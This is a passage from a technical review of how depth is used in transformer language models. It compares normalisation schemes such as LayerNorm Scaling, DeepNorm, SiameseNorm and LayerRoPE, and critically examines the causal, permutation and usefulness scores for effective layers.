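| 1B | 8.9B | 17.02 | 15.71 |
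| 7B | 20B | 14.7 | 12.2 |

The last row converts training losses of 2.69 and 2.50, from a separate series of models. It shows the largest gain, but those models were trained on only 20 billion tokens, fewer than three per parameter, so the comparison covers only an early stage of training. In a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, perplexity fell from 20.62 to 19.57.

LayerNorm Scaling also kept the variance of the 130-million-parameter model's last layer at about 25, compared with 175 for plain Pre-LN. When Sun and colleagues deleted single layers from that model, the damage was spread more evenly across layers than with Pre-LN, and deleting deep layers did more damage. This is their main evidence that the method makes deep layers more useful, but it comes from the smallest model in their table.

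A test of where to apply the LayerNorm Scaling factor gives a rough idea of how much of the improvement could be noise. Multiplying the stream by the factor before normalising it should have no effect, because normalisation removes any change of scale. In the 130-million-parameter model, this version had a perplexity of 26.97, compared with 26.73 for plain Pre-LN. The 0.24 difference therefore looks like random variation, and LayerNorm Scaling's improvement of 0.97 is about four times as large.

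In the same test, scaling each sublayer's output instead of its input gave a perplexity of 26.53, barely better than plain Pre-LN. Both versions make updates smaller, so smaller updates alone probably don't explain the benefit of scaling the input. Scaling the input also has other effects, such as making attention less selective, because attention scores multiply two quantities computed from that input. In an image model, however, scaling the input lowered accuracy from 67.91% to 66.43%, while scaling the output raised it to 68.75%.

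### Computation that moved earlier

Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, trained models with LayerNorm Scaling as a comparison for a method that adds layers during training. They trained a 360-million-parameter model with 32 layers on 200 billion tokens and a 1.7-billion-parameter model with 24 layers on 400 billion, far more than the original LayerNorm Scaling experiments used.

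| Measure | 360M, Pre-LN | 360M, scaled | 1.7B, Pre-LN | 1.7B, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on unseen text | 2.18 | 2.16 | 1.96 | 1.97 |
| Reasoning primitives | 30.06% | 31.38% | 34.84% | 44.38% |
| Maths word problems | 3.69% | 2.89% | 13.75% | 11.00% |

The reasoning primitives are simple artificial tasks, such as continuing a copied list of words or recalling the value of a variable. Almost half of the gain at 1.7 billion parameters came from one of the five tasks, which presents the variables in a mathematical format. Its score rose from 48.8% to 71.9%. On word problems, the larger model did worse with LayerNorm Scaling than with Pre-LN. The gap widened after further training on mathematical text, when the model scored 17.84% with LayerNorm Scaling and 23.28% with Pre-LN.

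Kapl and colleagues didn't repeat the LayerNorm Scaling runs with another random seed. They did use a second seed for one of the small models that had grown during training, and its score on the primitives changed from 28.18% to 34.08%. The 1.32-point difference at 360 million parameters could therefore easily be due to chance, while the 9.54-point difference at 1.7 billion is harder to explain that way.

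At both sizes, LayerNorm Scaling made the model depend more on earlier layers by three measures, the opposite of what its designers intended. The depth score fell, which means that the processing of later tokens depended more on low layers. Kapl and colleagues also found that tuned lens predictions agreed with the final ones at an earlier layer than in the Pre-LN model, and that skipping a late layer had less effect on the layers above it.

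The simple model of independent updates predicts this result. Suppose that a sublayer's output shrinks in proportion to its input, so that update l has a size of 1/√l and a variance of 1/l. Then

```
variance entering layer l  = 1 + ( 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(l−1) )
relative size of update l  = (1/√l) / √(variance entering layer l)
```

At layer 16 the variance is about 4.3, so the relative size of the update is 0.25/2.08, or 0.12. At layer 64 it is 0.125/2.39, or 0.05. Without scaling, the relative sizes were 0.25 and 0.125. LayerNorm Scaling slows the growth of the stream, but it shrinks the late updates by a larger factor.

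The variances that Sun and colleagues measured give a similar result. If the weights were equal, the relative size of the last update in their 12-layer model would be proportional to 1/√175, or 0.076, without scaling and (1/√12)/√25, or 0.058, with it. Any benefit to later layers must therefore come from what the model learns when its residual stream grows more slowly during training.

During training, the model learns to reverse much of the scaling. Srivastava and Kanan measured this in a 24-layer model with 1.3 billion parameters by combining the fixed factor with the learned weights that follow normalisation. The fixed factor alone would reduce the last layer's attention input to 0.20 of the first layer's, but with the learned weights included, the ratio never fell below about 0.75. The method still had a lasting effect, though a different one from what its formula suggests. The residual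 stream ended with less than a third of the variance it had under plain Pre-LN.

### Learning rate and initialisation

The two sets of results might conflict because of the learning rate, which sets how far training moves the weights at each step. Kapl and colleagues used the same rate for both methods and report no separate tuning for LayerNorm Scaling. Srivastava and Kanan tuned each method separately, in models with 58 million to 554 million parameters. The best rate for LayerNorm Scaling was either the same as for Pre-LN or twice as high, and extrapolating to 1.3 billion parameters gave a rate four times as high. A shared rate could therefore have put LayerNorm Scaling at a disadvantage.

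This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Kapl and colleagues trained their larger model at a peak learning rate of 0.0005. Sun, Song and colleagues used the same rate for both methods at a billion parameters, and LayerNorm Scaling clearly performed better. Srivastava and Kanan also used it for models with 6.7 billion parameters, and LayerNorm Scaling lowered the loss from 2.545 to 2.464. But the right learning rate also depends on the number of tokens per step, and Kapl and colleagues used about fifteen times as many. None of these runs shows whether a higher rate would move computation back to later layers.

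Initialisation, the choice of random starting weights, probably matters more. Scaled initialisation starts some of each layer's weights at smaller values in deeper models, so the stream grows less at first. Sun and colleagues tested it alone and together with LayerNorm Scaling:

| Method | Perplexity at 130M | Perplexity at 250M |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 26.73 | 21.92 |
| Scaled initialisation | 26.04 | 20.98 |
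| LayerNorm Scaling | 25.76 | 20.35 |
| Both | 25.80 | 20.79 |

Scaled initialisation alone gives 71% of the improvement at 130 million parameters and 60% at 250 million. Adding LayerNorm Scaling to a model that already uses scaled initialisation lowers perplexity by only about 0.2. Sun and colleagues advise against combining the two.

In a test by Li and colleagues, scaled initialisation also reduced the advantage of Mix-LN from 2.23 points of perplexity to 0.86. Much of the gain from these normalisation methods over plain Pre-LN may therefore come from a better start to training. But at a billion parameters, LayerNorm Scaling still beat a related form of scaled initialisation, with a perplexity of 17.28 against 19.30.

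Kapl and colleagues don't say how they initialised their models. If they used scaled initialisation, that could explain why LayerNorm Scaling hardly changed the loss, but not obviously why computation moved to earlier layers.

They suggest that the benefit fades in larger models, but the gains at 7 billion parameters are evidence against this. Training length could also explain the different results. Kapl and colleagues used about 235 tokens per parameter for their larger model and 556 for the smaller one, while Sun and colleagues used fewer than 20 for the five models listed earlier, from 130 million to 7 billion parameters. But LayerNorm Scaling can still help with longer training. Srivastava and Kanan used 80 tokens per parameter, and at 1.3 billion parameters it raised average accuracy on seven tests from 48.0% to 50.9%. Sun and colleagues also trained a 60-million-parameter model on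 20 billion tokens, or about 333 per parameter, and LayerNorm Scaling still gave the lower loss. The groups also used different text lengths and amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so the cause is still unclear.

The evidence about layers themselves isn't directly comparable either, because Sun and colleagues deleted layers and measured accuracy, while Kapl and colleagues measured effects on later layers and tokens and the layer at which predictions settled. Late layers could matter more for the current prediction while passing less on to later tokens, but the tuned-lens result is hard to reconcile with this because predictions settled earlier under LayerNorm Scaling. Kapl and colleagues provide the stronger evidence on where computation happens because they used several tests on much larger models trained for longer.

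### Giving the old stream more weight

DeepNorm, an older method for training transformers with up to 1,000 layers, keeps Post-LN but multiplies the incoming stream by a constant α before adding the update:

```
h_new = Norm( α · h + F(h) ),   with α = (2L)^(1/4)
```

DeepNorm, a Post-LN variant, multiplies the incoming stream by α = (2L)^(1/4) before adding each update, where L is the number of layers. It also multiplies the initial size of some weights by (8L)^(−1/4). For 32 layers, α is 2.83 and the second factor is 0.25. An update as large as the old stream would then reduce the older content by only 6%, instead of 29% under ordinary Post-LN. Every layer's update gets the same relative weight, so late layers aren't diluted, but all updates are smaller relative to the stream than under ordinary Post-LN. KEEL, another Post-LN design, also gives the incoming stream more weight than the update.

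Li and colleagues found that DeepNorm performed about as well as Pre-LN in language models with 71 million parameters, with a perplexity of 34.87 against 34.77, but its training failed at a billion. *SiameseNorm* compared the two at 1.3 billion parameters and three learning rates. DeepNorm was worse at the two lower rates (12.95 against 11.21, and 11.47 against 10.84) and failed at the highest. Li and colleagues found the same sensitivity to learning rate in other designs based on Post-LN, some of which beat Pre-LN at low rates but failed at high ones.

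### Two streams instead of one

SiameseNorm avoids choosing between Pre-LN and Post-LN by keeping two residual streams, X and Y. The same sublayer serves both, so the method adds less than 0.1% to the parameters and computation. In its basic form, each step is

```
O     = F( X + Norm(Y) )
X_new = Norm( X + O )
Y_new = Y + O
```

Normalisation keeps X at a steady size, so later updates can still change it substantially. Y grows as in Pre-LN and gives the training signal a direct path to the early layers. The full version also normalises the combined input and shrinks the updates to X with depth.

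Li and colleagues deleted single layers from 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, and measured the loss on web text. Throughout the model, deleting a layer raised the loss more with SiameseNorm than with Pre-LN. Deletion doesn't distinguish between the senses of contribution, and in SiameseNorm it also removes the layer's update from two streams at once, so some of the extra loss may come from the greater disruption.

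Perplexity improved too, from 10.84 to 10.43 in the same training setting. In models of about 390 million parameters, the advantage over Pre-LN grew from 1.32 points with 10 layers to 2.04 with 80. This growth is expected if SiameseNorm makes better use of depth, though the loss alone isn't enough to confirm it.

Another experiment in the paper suggests that reducing the stream's growth isn't enough. Li and colleagues normalised the token vectors before the first layer of a Pre-LN model, which raised their initial length from about 2 to 45. The stream's length then changed less across the early layers, but perplexity rose by 0.4, probably because the first updates were added to a much longer stream and so changed its direction less.

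### Letting the stream grow

LayerRoPE rejects the idea that the stream's growth is a fault. Srivastava and Kanan propose controlling how much each sublayer reads and writes instead. They replace the separate normalisation weights of each layer with one shared set, which they scale and rotate according to depth. With layers counted from 0, the scaling factor is

```
e^a · (l + 1)^b
```

where the model learns a and b separately for the input and output of attention and of the MLP. The rotation mixes the shared weights in pairs, by an angle that also changes with depth. In the language-model experiments, b starts at −0.5 everywhere, which is the same decline with depth as in LayerNorm Scaling. During training, the models kept b negative for the inputs but made it positive for the outputs. At 1.3 billion parameters, the factor for what sublayers write grew 6- to 25-fold from the first layer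 to the last.

The stream consequently ended with four times the variance it had under Pre-LN and fourteen times the variance it had under LayerNorm Scaling. LayerRoPE nevertheless had the lowest loss at every size from 58 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and Srivastava and Kanan estimate that it reached Pre-LN's best loss with 3.4 times less computation. Large variance therefore doesn't prevent good training. Later layers can offset dilution by adding larger updates to the stream, even though this makes the stream grow faster.

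To test extreme depth, Srivastava and Kanan trained models with 48 to 512 layers on 2.6 billion tokens each. At a shared learning rate, the methods behaved as follows:

| Method | What happened as the number of layers grew |
|---|---|
| Post-LN | Training failed from 192 layers |
| LayerNorm Scaling | Loss got worse beyond 96 layers |
| Pre-LN | Loss stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512 |
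| DeepNorm | Loss improved at every step, but stayed well above LayerRoPE's |
| LayerRoPE | Loss improved almost steadily up to 512 layers |

Tuning the learning rate separately for each method and depth let Post-LN train with up to 256 layers, but LayerNorm Scaling still got worse beyond 96 layers. LayerRoPE kept the lowest loss at every depth. These models were 128 numbers wide, far narrower than practical language models, and the results for 512 layers come from a single random seed.

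Srivastava and Kanan measured the loss in these runs but not the contribution of individual layers. The number of parameters rose with depth, from 18 million to 111 million, so a lower loss at 512 layers doesn't show that the added layers build on one another. The added layers could instead have lowered the loss by averaging out errors, as Liu and colleagues proposed for the middle layers of existing models.

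## Scoring layers in models trained with 12 to 32 layers

Muhtar and colleagues scored the layers of their 12- to 32-layer models in three ways. All three scores fell as the models got deeper, but the number of effective layers still rose. The researchers attribute the fall to the growing variance of the residual stream, though the scoring formulas may account for part of it.

### Four models of the same width

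The four models share a Pre-LN design with a width of 2,048, an MLP width of 8,192 and 16 attention heads. Each was trained on 10 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, in sequences of up to 1,024 tokens.

For each depth, Muhtar and colleagues tried five learning rates from 0.00005 to 0.001 and kept the one with the best validation results. The best rate was 0.001, the highest they tried, for 12, 16 and 24 layers, and 0.0008 for 32 layers. Three of the four models might therefore have done better at a higher rate. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that 0.002 worked best for Pre-LN models with about 400 million parameters, although they used about four times as many tokens per step, which usually favours higher rates. They also found that the learning rate can change layer measurements like these, so a poorly tuned rate could affect the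 scores as well as the loss.

The deeper models in this experiment are also larger. Each added layer brings about 70 million parameters, so the deepest model is two and a half times as large as the shallowest, but both train on the same amount of text. The deepest model gets just over 4 training tokens per parameter, compared with 11 for the 12-layer model and the 20 that Wang and colleagues use, following a common rule of thumb. Some layers that look idle might have become useful with more training. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by making deeper models narrower, which keeps the number of parameters about the same.

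### Three scores for a whole model

The causal score starts from the pairwise causal effect C(s,l), which is the relative change in layer l's update when the model skips layer s. For each skipped layer, Muhtar and colleagues average this effect over all the layers above it. They then average over the N skipped layers and divide by √N:

```
causal score = 1/√N · 1/N · Σ [ 1/(N−s−1) · Σ C(s,l) ]
```

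The outer sum runs over s = 0 … N−1 and the inner sum over l = s+1 … N−1. This score measures only a layer's contribution to later layers.

For the permutation score, two layers exchange places and everything else stays as it was. The idea comes from Kapl and colleagues, who swapped blocks of layers and looked at accuracy on individual tasks. Muhtar and colleagues swap single layers and use the loss instead:

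```
P(i,j) = | loss after swapping i and j − normal loss | / normal loss
permutation score = average of P(i,j) over all N(N−1)/2 pairs
```

A score near zero means that the layers are almost interchangeable.

The usefulness score applies the linear-replacement test to each layer in turn, with a matrix fitted by least squares:

```
usefulness score = share of layers for which
                   loss with the matrix / normal loss > 1 + α,   with α = 0.1
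```

This score is the effective depth ratio for that test, so multiplying it by the total number of layers gives the number of effective layers. Like the permutation score, it mixes all three senses of contribution.

### A four-layer example

Take an invented model with layers 0 to 3 and a normal loss of 2.0. Skipping and replacing its layers gives these measurements:

| Layer | Effect of skipping it on each later layer | Average effect | Loss with a matrix in its place |
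|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.7 | 3.00 (+50%) |
| 1 | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.12 (+6%) |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.30 (+15%) |
| 3 | (no later layers) | 0 | 2.50 (+25%) |

Swapping layer 0 with layers 1, 2 and 3 raises the loss to 5.0, 6.0 and 6.0, so P is 1.5, 2.0 and 2.0. Swapping 1 with 2 gives a loss of 2.2, 1 with 3 gives 2.6, and 2 with 3 gives 2.2, so P is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. The three scores are then

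```
causal score      = 1/√4 · (0.7 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0)/4          = 0.15
permutation score = (1.5 + 2.0 + 2.0 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1)/6   = 1.0
usefulness score  = 3/4                                      = 0.75
```

The printed formula for the causal score divides by zero at the last layer because there are no layers above it. The example counts that term as 0, which seems to be the intention.

Layer 1 strongly affects the layers above it but fails the usefulness test, because a matrix can reproduce nearly all of what the layer does. Layer 3 passes that test but adds nothing to the causal score. Nearly all of the permutation score comes from the three swaps that involve layer 0; the other three average only 0.17.

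### What the added layers bought

The table shows how Muhtar and colleagues' models performed and how many of their layers passed the usefulness test:

| Layers | Parameters | Effective layers | Effective depth ratio | Perplexity | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 900M | 12 | 100% | 13.72 | 59.0% | 47.2% |
| 16 | 1.2B | 13 | 81% | 13.65 | 60.5% | 47.2% |
| 24 | 1.7B | 15 | 63% | 13.53 | 61.2% | 47.5% |
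| 32 | 2.3B | 18 | 56% | 13.47 | 61.7% | 48.6% |

The differences between neighbouring rows show how much each block of added layers bought:

| Step | Layers added | Effective layers gained | Gain per added layer | Fall in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 16 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 16 to 24 | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 24 to 32 | 8 | 3 | 0.38 | 0.06 |

Overall, 20 added layers bought six effective ones, so each effective layer cost more than three layers and about 230 million parameters. The return did not diminish within this range. The ratio falls because all 12 layers of the shallowest model pass the test, while only about three in ten of the added ones increase the count. (The models trained separately, so this doesn't mean that the first 12 layers of the deepest model all pass.)

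The number of effective layers is a poor guide to performance. Adding the last eight layers increased that number the most but lowered perplexity the least, although the shortage of training text may have held back the largest model. Muhtar and colleagues also compared two models with about 1.2 billion parameters each, one with 16 layers and the other with 32 narrower ones. The 16-layer model had a usefulness score of 0.75, or 12 effective layers, and the 32-layer model had a score of 0.53, or 17 effective layers. Yet the deeper model's average accuracy on HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, a set of harder science questions, was 0.5 points lower.

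In the 32-layer model, Muhtar and colleagues count 18 layers that pass the test and 14 that fail. They conclude that most of the layers contribute minimally, but the failing layers are a minority.

### Figures that do not match

The usefulness scores in the paper's text don't match its table. In the text, the score drops from 0.75 at 12 layers to 0.53 at 32, which would mean 9 and 17 effective layers. The table lists 12 and 18 effective layers, which correspond to scores of 1.00 and 0.56, and the next sentence of the text also uses 12 and 18. The two models with 1.2 billion parameters have the same scores of 0.75 and 0.53, so the text may have copied them from that comparison by mistake.

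If the table's figures are right, the ratio falls by 44 percentage points and the count rises by six. If the text's figures are right, the ratio falls by 22 points and the count rises by eight.

The scores for the 16-layer model also conflict, but by less. The table's 13 effective layers give a score of 0.81, while the comparison at 1.2 billion parameters gives 0.75 for a model with the same width, learning rate, text length and number of training tokens. Two tables in the appendix also give 0.75 and 0.81 for what appears to be the same configuration. The two scores differ by one effective layer, since each adds 1/16, or 0.0625, to the score of a 16-layer model.

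However, a difference of one effective layer is enough to change the pattern of returns. If the 16-layer model had 12 effective layers, the first four added layers would have produced no gain in effective layers, and the next eight would have produced a gain of three. The table gives no error ranges, so the apparent improvement in the last step could also be noise.

### How depth enters the causal score

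The factor 1/√N gives deeper models a lower causal score even if their layers influence one another just as strongly. The factor is 0.289 for 12 layers and 0.177 for 32, which alone reduces the 32-layer model's score to 0.61 times the 12-layer model's. The last layer's score of zero offsets a little of this, because a single zero lowers an average of 32 terms less than an average of 12. With both effects included, the ratio is 0.65.

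The averages already allow for the number of layers, although Muhtar and colleagues describe dividing by √N as a normalisation for depth. Dilution should already make skipping one layer matter less to later layers in a deeper model, so dividing by √N counts the same decline twice. Any correction for dilution should go in the opposite direction.

The published scores are also hard to reconcile with the formula. For a 16-layer model trained on texts of 1,024 tokens, but on 5 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, Muhtar and colleagues report a causal score of 0.28. The formula multiplies the average effect by 1/4, and the zero for the last layer multiplies it by another 15/16. Working backwards gives

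```
average pairwise effect = 0.28 / ( 1/4 · 15/16 ) = 1.19
```

This would mean that skipping a layer typically changes each later update by more than that update's length. Such a large average is unlikely, since Wang and colleagues found that only about 1% of the pairs in the last three quarters of a 32-layer Pre-LN model had an effect above 0.45. Muhtar and colleagues' formula doesn't specify how to combine tokens, so the average may be high because they took the largest effect over all tokens, as Csordás and colleagues did. Alternatively, they may have left out the factor 1/√N when they calculated the scores. If so, the average effect would be about 0.30, which is much more plausible, and the objection to the factor would apply to the formula but not to the reported decline.

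The score gives every skipped layer the same weight, regardless of how many layers are above it. In a 32-layer model, layer 0 has 31 layers above it and layer 30 has one, so the effect of layer 30 on layer 31 counts as much as all 31 effects of layer 0 combined. That one pair has a weight of 1/32 even if layer 31 mostly prepares the output and reacts little to layer 30. An average over all pairs would give it a weight of 1/496.

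Even a correctly normalised causal score would leave out a layer's direct effect on the current prediction, which was the largest effect of the late layers in Llama 3.1 70B.

### Swaps that involve the first layers

A few influential early layers can dominate the average in both the causal and the permutation score, which can hide differences among later layers. Wang and colleagues found that the first few layers were important in almost all of the ten designs they tested. They therefore replaced the global averages with a count of strong effects among pairs of layers in the last three quarters of each model.

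The permutation score can also decline with depth if the number of important early layers stays fixed. Suppose that swapping the first layer with any other doubles the loss, so that P is 1, and that all other swaps do nothing. The first layer is in 11 of the 66 pairs in a 12-layer model and 31 of the 496 pairs in a 32-layer model. The score would fall from 0.17 to 0.06, even though each swap involving the first layer doubles the loss in both models and the other layers are equally interchangeable.

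The averages also don't show how unevenly the damage is spread across swaps. The same 16-layer model that had a causal score of 0.28 had a permutation score of 0.46. The average swap raised its loss from 2.69 to about 3.93, which corresponds to a perplexity of 51 instead of 15. Most swaps may have done moderate damage, or a few may have done disastrous damage. A model that guesses at random from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8, so a swap that reduces this model to guessing has a P of about 3 and adds as much to the average as 30 swaps that each raise the loss by 10%.

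A low permutation score also doesn't mean that the layers are unused. If layers average out one another's errors, as Liu and colleagues proposed, they could be swapped freely and the model would still need all of them. In a related case, Kapl and colleagues found that models that had gained layers during training tolerated swaps of whole blocks better than ordinary models did, yet their later layers mattered more for processing later tokens.

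### What a fitted matrix can and cannot replace

Muhtar and colleagues call the layers that fail the usefulness test "wasted", but a layer can do necessary work and still fail.

Suppose one layer writes an answer along one direction of the residual stream, but the output matrix reads a different direction. A later layer copies the answer from the first direction to the second, and without it the prediction would be wrong. The test still classifies this later layer as wasted, because replacing it with a matrix that does the same copying does not raise the loss. In Su and colleagues' deletion experiments, a fitted matrix prevented much of the damage, which suggests that real layers do this kind of work.

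Such layers are still arguably inefficient. At a width of 2,048, a full matrix has 4.2 million entries, while a layer of these models has about 70 million parameters. If the matrix works nearly as well as the layer, most of the layer's parameters and computation are unnecessary, even though its output is needed.

The score, which Muhtar and colleagues describe as the model's effective nonlinear depth, also counts layers that move information between tokens. The matrix predicts a vector's new value from its old one, apparently for each token separately, so it can't use information from other tokens. If a layer's attention always copies a vector unchanged from the previous token, the copying is linear, but the matrix can't reproduce it. The layer therefore passes if the loss depends on that information.

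The fitting method may make some layers look more useful than they are. Least squares favours the directions in which the layer's output varies most, which may not be the ones that matter most for the prediction. A matrix trained to keep the model's loss low might replace more layers successfully, which would reduce the number of effective layers.

Spreading the same work over more layers can reduce the number of effective layers. In these models, a layer counts as effective only if replacing it raises the loss by at least about 0.26. If replacing any one layer of a 12-layer model raises the loss by 0.40, all 12 layers are effective. If each layer's work were then split evenly between two layers, so that replacing either one raised the loss by 0.20, the new model would have 24 layers and no effective ones, even though it would do the same work and depend on every layer.

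Muhtar and colleagues' models don't split all their work this evenly, because the number of effective layers rose with depth. But some of the 14 failing layers in the deepest model could still each be doing part of a larger job, especially if Csordás and colleagues are right that a deeper model takes smaller steps towards the same result. The usefulness score can't show whether matrices could replace all 14 at once, because it measures the effect of replacing one layer at a time, and those effects don't simply add up.

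### Where to put the threshold

The 10% cut-off is a choice, and a different one would change the usefulness score in the four-layer example. All four layers pass at 5%, three pass at 10%, and only layers 0 and 3 pass at 20%, which gives scores of 1.00, 0.75 and 0.50.

In an appendix, Muhtar and colleagues repeat the count with thresholds of 5%, 10% and 20%. At a text length of 1,024 tokens, 4 of 16 layers and 9 of 32 lie between 5% and 20%. Hardly any would lie there if layers fell into two clear categories, as the paper argues in treating the exact threshold as unimportant. Raising the threshold from 5% to 20% lowers the usefulness score by 0.25 in the 16-layer model and by 0.28 in the 32-layer one. In the table of results, doubling the depth from 16 layers to 32 also lowers the score by 0.25.

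A shared threshold still allows a comparison between models if about the same share of layers lies close to it in each. But with a quarter or more of the layers in the middle range, small differences between training runs could move a layer across the threshold, which may be why the same 16-layer configuration had 12 effective layers in one run and 13 in another. Averaging the rises in loss, instead of counting how many exceed 10%, would remove the need for a threshold, but the first layers might dominate this score too.

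## How sparsity, weight decay and sequence length change the count

The share of effective layers fell with depth in the 12- to 32-layer models, but Muhtar and colleagues argue that several common training and design choices keep more layers effective by slowing the growth of the residual stream's variance. They call these choices forms of sparsity because each is supposed to reduce how much the parts of the model interact.

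The tests covered weight decay, longer training texts, grouped-query attention and mixture-of-experts. In the 16-layer test models, the best settings added one or two effective layers. Two runs of what appears to be the same model differed by one effective layer, so a gain of one needs support from other measurements.

### A limit on how fast variance can grow

The theory describes a simplified network in which each layer sets some entries of the stream to zero, multiplies the result by a random matrix and adds it back:

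```
r(l+1) = r(l) + u(l),   with u(l) = W(l) · D(l) · r(l)
```

D(l) is the mask that removes entries. Two numbers describe a layer: at most a share ρ of the stream's variance survives the mask, and the matrix multiplies what is left by at most α. (Variance here means the average squared length of a vector.) For a single layer,

```
Var(u)     ≤ αρ · Var(r)
Var(r + u) = Var(r) + Var(u) + 2 · average of (r · u)
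           ≤ Var(r) · ( 1 + αρ + 2√(αρ) )
           = Var(r) · ( 1 + √(αρ) )²
```

The third line uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average product of two vectors to the product of their typical lengths. Applying the result to L layers in a row gives

```
Var(r(L)) ≤ Var(r(0)) · ( 1 + √(αρ) )^(2L)
```

For 32 layers with α = 0.01, the variance can grow at most 446-fold without a mask (ρ = 1) and at most 23-fold with a mask that keeps a quarter of the variance (ρ = 0.25).

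These limits are far above the growth such a network would normally show, because they assume that every update points exactly along the stream. If the random weights average zero, the product term disappears and each layer multiplies the variance by at most 1 + αρ. Over 32 layers, the variance then grows at most 1.37-fold without the mask and 1.08-fold with it.

The lack of normalisation is a bigger problem. Each update in the simplified network is computed from the stream at its full size, so it grows along with the stream, and the network lacks the dilution of later layers that sparsity is supposed to reduce. A sparser mask even makes every update smaller relative to the stream.

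Adding normalisation doesn't rescue the argument. Take the earlier example of independent updates, but give each one a variance of v instead of 1. For the 32nd layer,

```
variance of the stream it receives = 1 + 31v
relative size of its update        = √v / √(1 + 31v)
```

If v is 1, the variance is 32 and the relative size is 0.177. If sparsity reduces v to 0.25, the variance falls to 8.75 and the relative size falls slightly to 0.169. Shrinking all updates equally therefore reduces the variance without giving late layers more influence. To increase their influence, a mechanism would have to shrink early updates more than late ones, or change what the layers learn.

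The theorem also requires masks that are independent of the weights, whereas in a trained model the two develop together. Muhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and call the result an analogy for sparsity that arises in training, so the case for trained models rests on the experiments. In the abstract in the ICML listing, they write only that "sparsity-like mechanisms" are "associated with improved depth utilization".

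### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step:

```
W_new = (1 − ηλ) · W − η · G
```

Here η is the learning rate, λ the strength of the decay and G the change due to the training signal. At the peak learning rate of 0.001, a weight that received no training signal for 1,000 steps would keep 90% of its size with λ = 0.1, 37% with λ = 1 and 5% with λ = 3. Layers with smaller weights add smaller updates to the stream, so it grows less. The paper also includes a calculation for a single linear layer, in which the long-run variance from noise in the training signal is roughly proportional to η/λ.

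Muhtar and colleagues trained one model at each of five strengths, on 5 billion tokens:

| Weight decay | Perplexity | Causal score | Permutation score | Usefulness score | Effective layers (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.63 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 15.20 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 14.83 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 13 |
| 1.0 | 15.55 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 11 |
| 3.0 | 773.42 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 10 |

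Raising weight decay from 0 to 0.1 adds one effective layer. The other two scores also rise and perplexity falls by 0.80, so the gain is more credible than if only the count had risen. However, most language models already train with weight decay of about 0.1, so the result mainly shows what they would lose without it.

Beyond 0.1, the variance of the last layer keeps falling, to below 25 at the two highest strengths, but the number of effective layers falls too. Muhtar and colleagues call this over-dampening. Low variance alone therefore doesn't keep layers effective. In this table, the usefulness score follows the quality of the model's predictions more closely than it follows the variance.

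In the last row, the model has a perplexity of 773 and can hardly predict text, yet 10 of its 16 layers count as effective. The test is relative to the model's own loss, here 6.65, so a layer passes if replacing it makes a very bad model even worse. A matrix fitted to a stream with almost no variation might also do badly for purely numerical reasons. The causal and permutation scores do reflect the collapse.

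The best model in the table and the collapsed, useless one differ by only three effective layers. The ordinary 32-layer model, with a perplexity of 13.47, has a lower usefulness score (0.56) than the collapsed model. A difference of one layer is therefore weak evidence of how well a model works.

There is also little evidence that weight decay acts through sparsity. Muhtar and colleagues measured sparsity as the share of weights smaller than 0.1, 0.01 or 0.0001, and found that it rose with weight decay at all three thresholds. But the weights start with a standard deviation of 0.02, so nearly all of them are below 0.1 before training begins. Halving every weight would raise this measure without removing any connections.

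### Longer training texts

Attention weights for each token sum to one, so the average weight is smaller in a longer text. Muhtar and colleagues argue that models trained on longer texts learn to concentrate their attention on fewer tokens, and that this sparsity limits the variance.

Models trained on longer texts probably have sparser attention. On texts of 8,192 tokens, they had more attention weights below 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.000001. The result for 0.001 is weak evidence, because a head that attended equally to all earlier tokens would already have about 99% of its weights below that threshold. But the results for the two lower thresholds point the same way, as does entropy, a measure of how widely attention is spread. Muhtar and colleagues found the same pattern on shorter texts.

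The second part conflicts with the paper's own formula. If a head mixes independent values with variance σ², using attention weights a(i), then

```
variance of the mixture = σ² · Σ a(i)²
```

Equal attention to 4,096 tokens gives a variance of σ²/4096, while equal attention to only four gives σ²/4, so concentrating attention raises the variance. Muhtar and colleagues' proof that longer texts lower the variance covers only equal weights, the least sparse pattern possible.

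He and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, list three causes of redundancy in attention sublayers: sparse attention, token vectors that have become too similar, and small outputs. The two groups use different tests, but they disagree on whether sparse attention helps or hurts.

In the experiment, each model trained on 5 billion tokens, with 256 texts per step. The number of steps follows from those figures:

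| Tokens per text | Training steps | Perplexity | Causal score | Permutation score | Usefulness score | Effective layers (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76,300 | 18.51 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 11 |
| 512 | 38,100 | 15.71 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 12 |
| 1,024 | 19,100 | 14.77 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 12 |
| 2,048 | 9,500 | 14.51 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 13 |
| 4,096 | 4,800 | 14.52 | 0.31 | 0.81 (0.51 in other tables) | 0.81 | 13 |
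| 8,192 | 2,400 | 16.30 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 12 |

The permutation score of 0.81 at 4,096 tokens is almost certainly a mistake. Two other tables in the paper give 0.51 for what appears to be the same model, with the same perplexity, causal score and usefulness score. A score of 0.51 also fits the neighbouring rows, and 0.81 is the number in the next column.

Performance worsens at 8,192 tokens, which Muhtar and colleagues again attribute to over-dampening. A simpler explanation is that this model trained for too few steps. It had about 2,400 steps, and the learning rate was still rising from near zero for the first 1,000. The 256-token model had 32 times as many steps.

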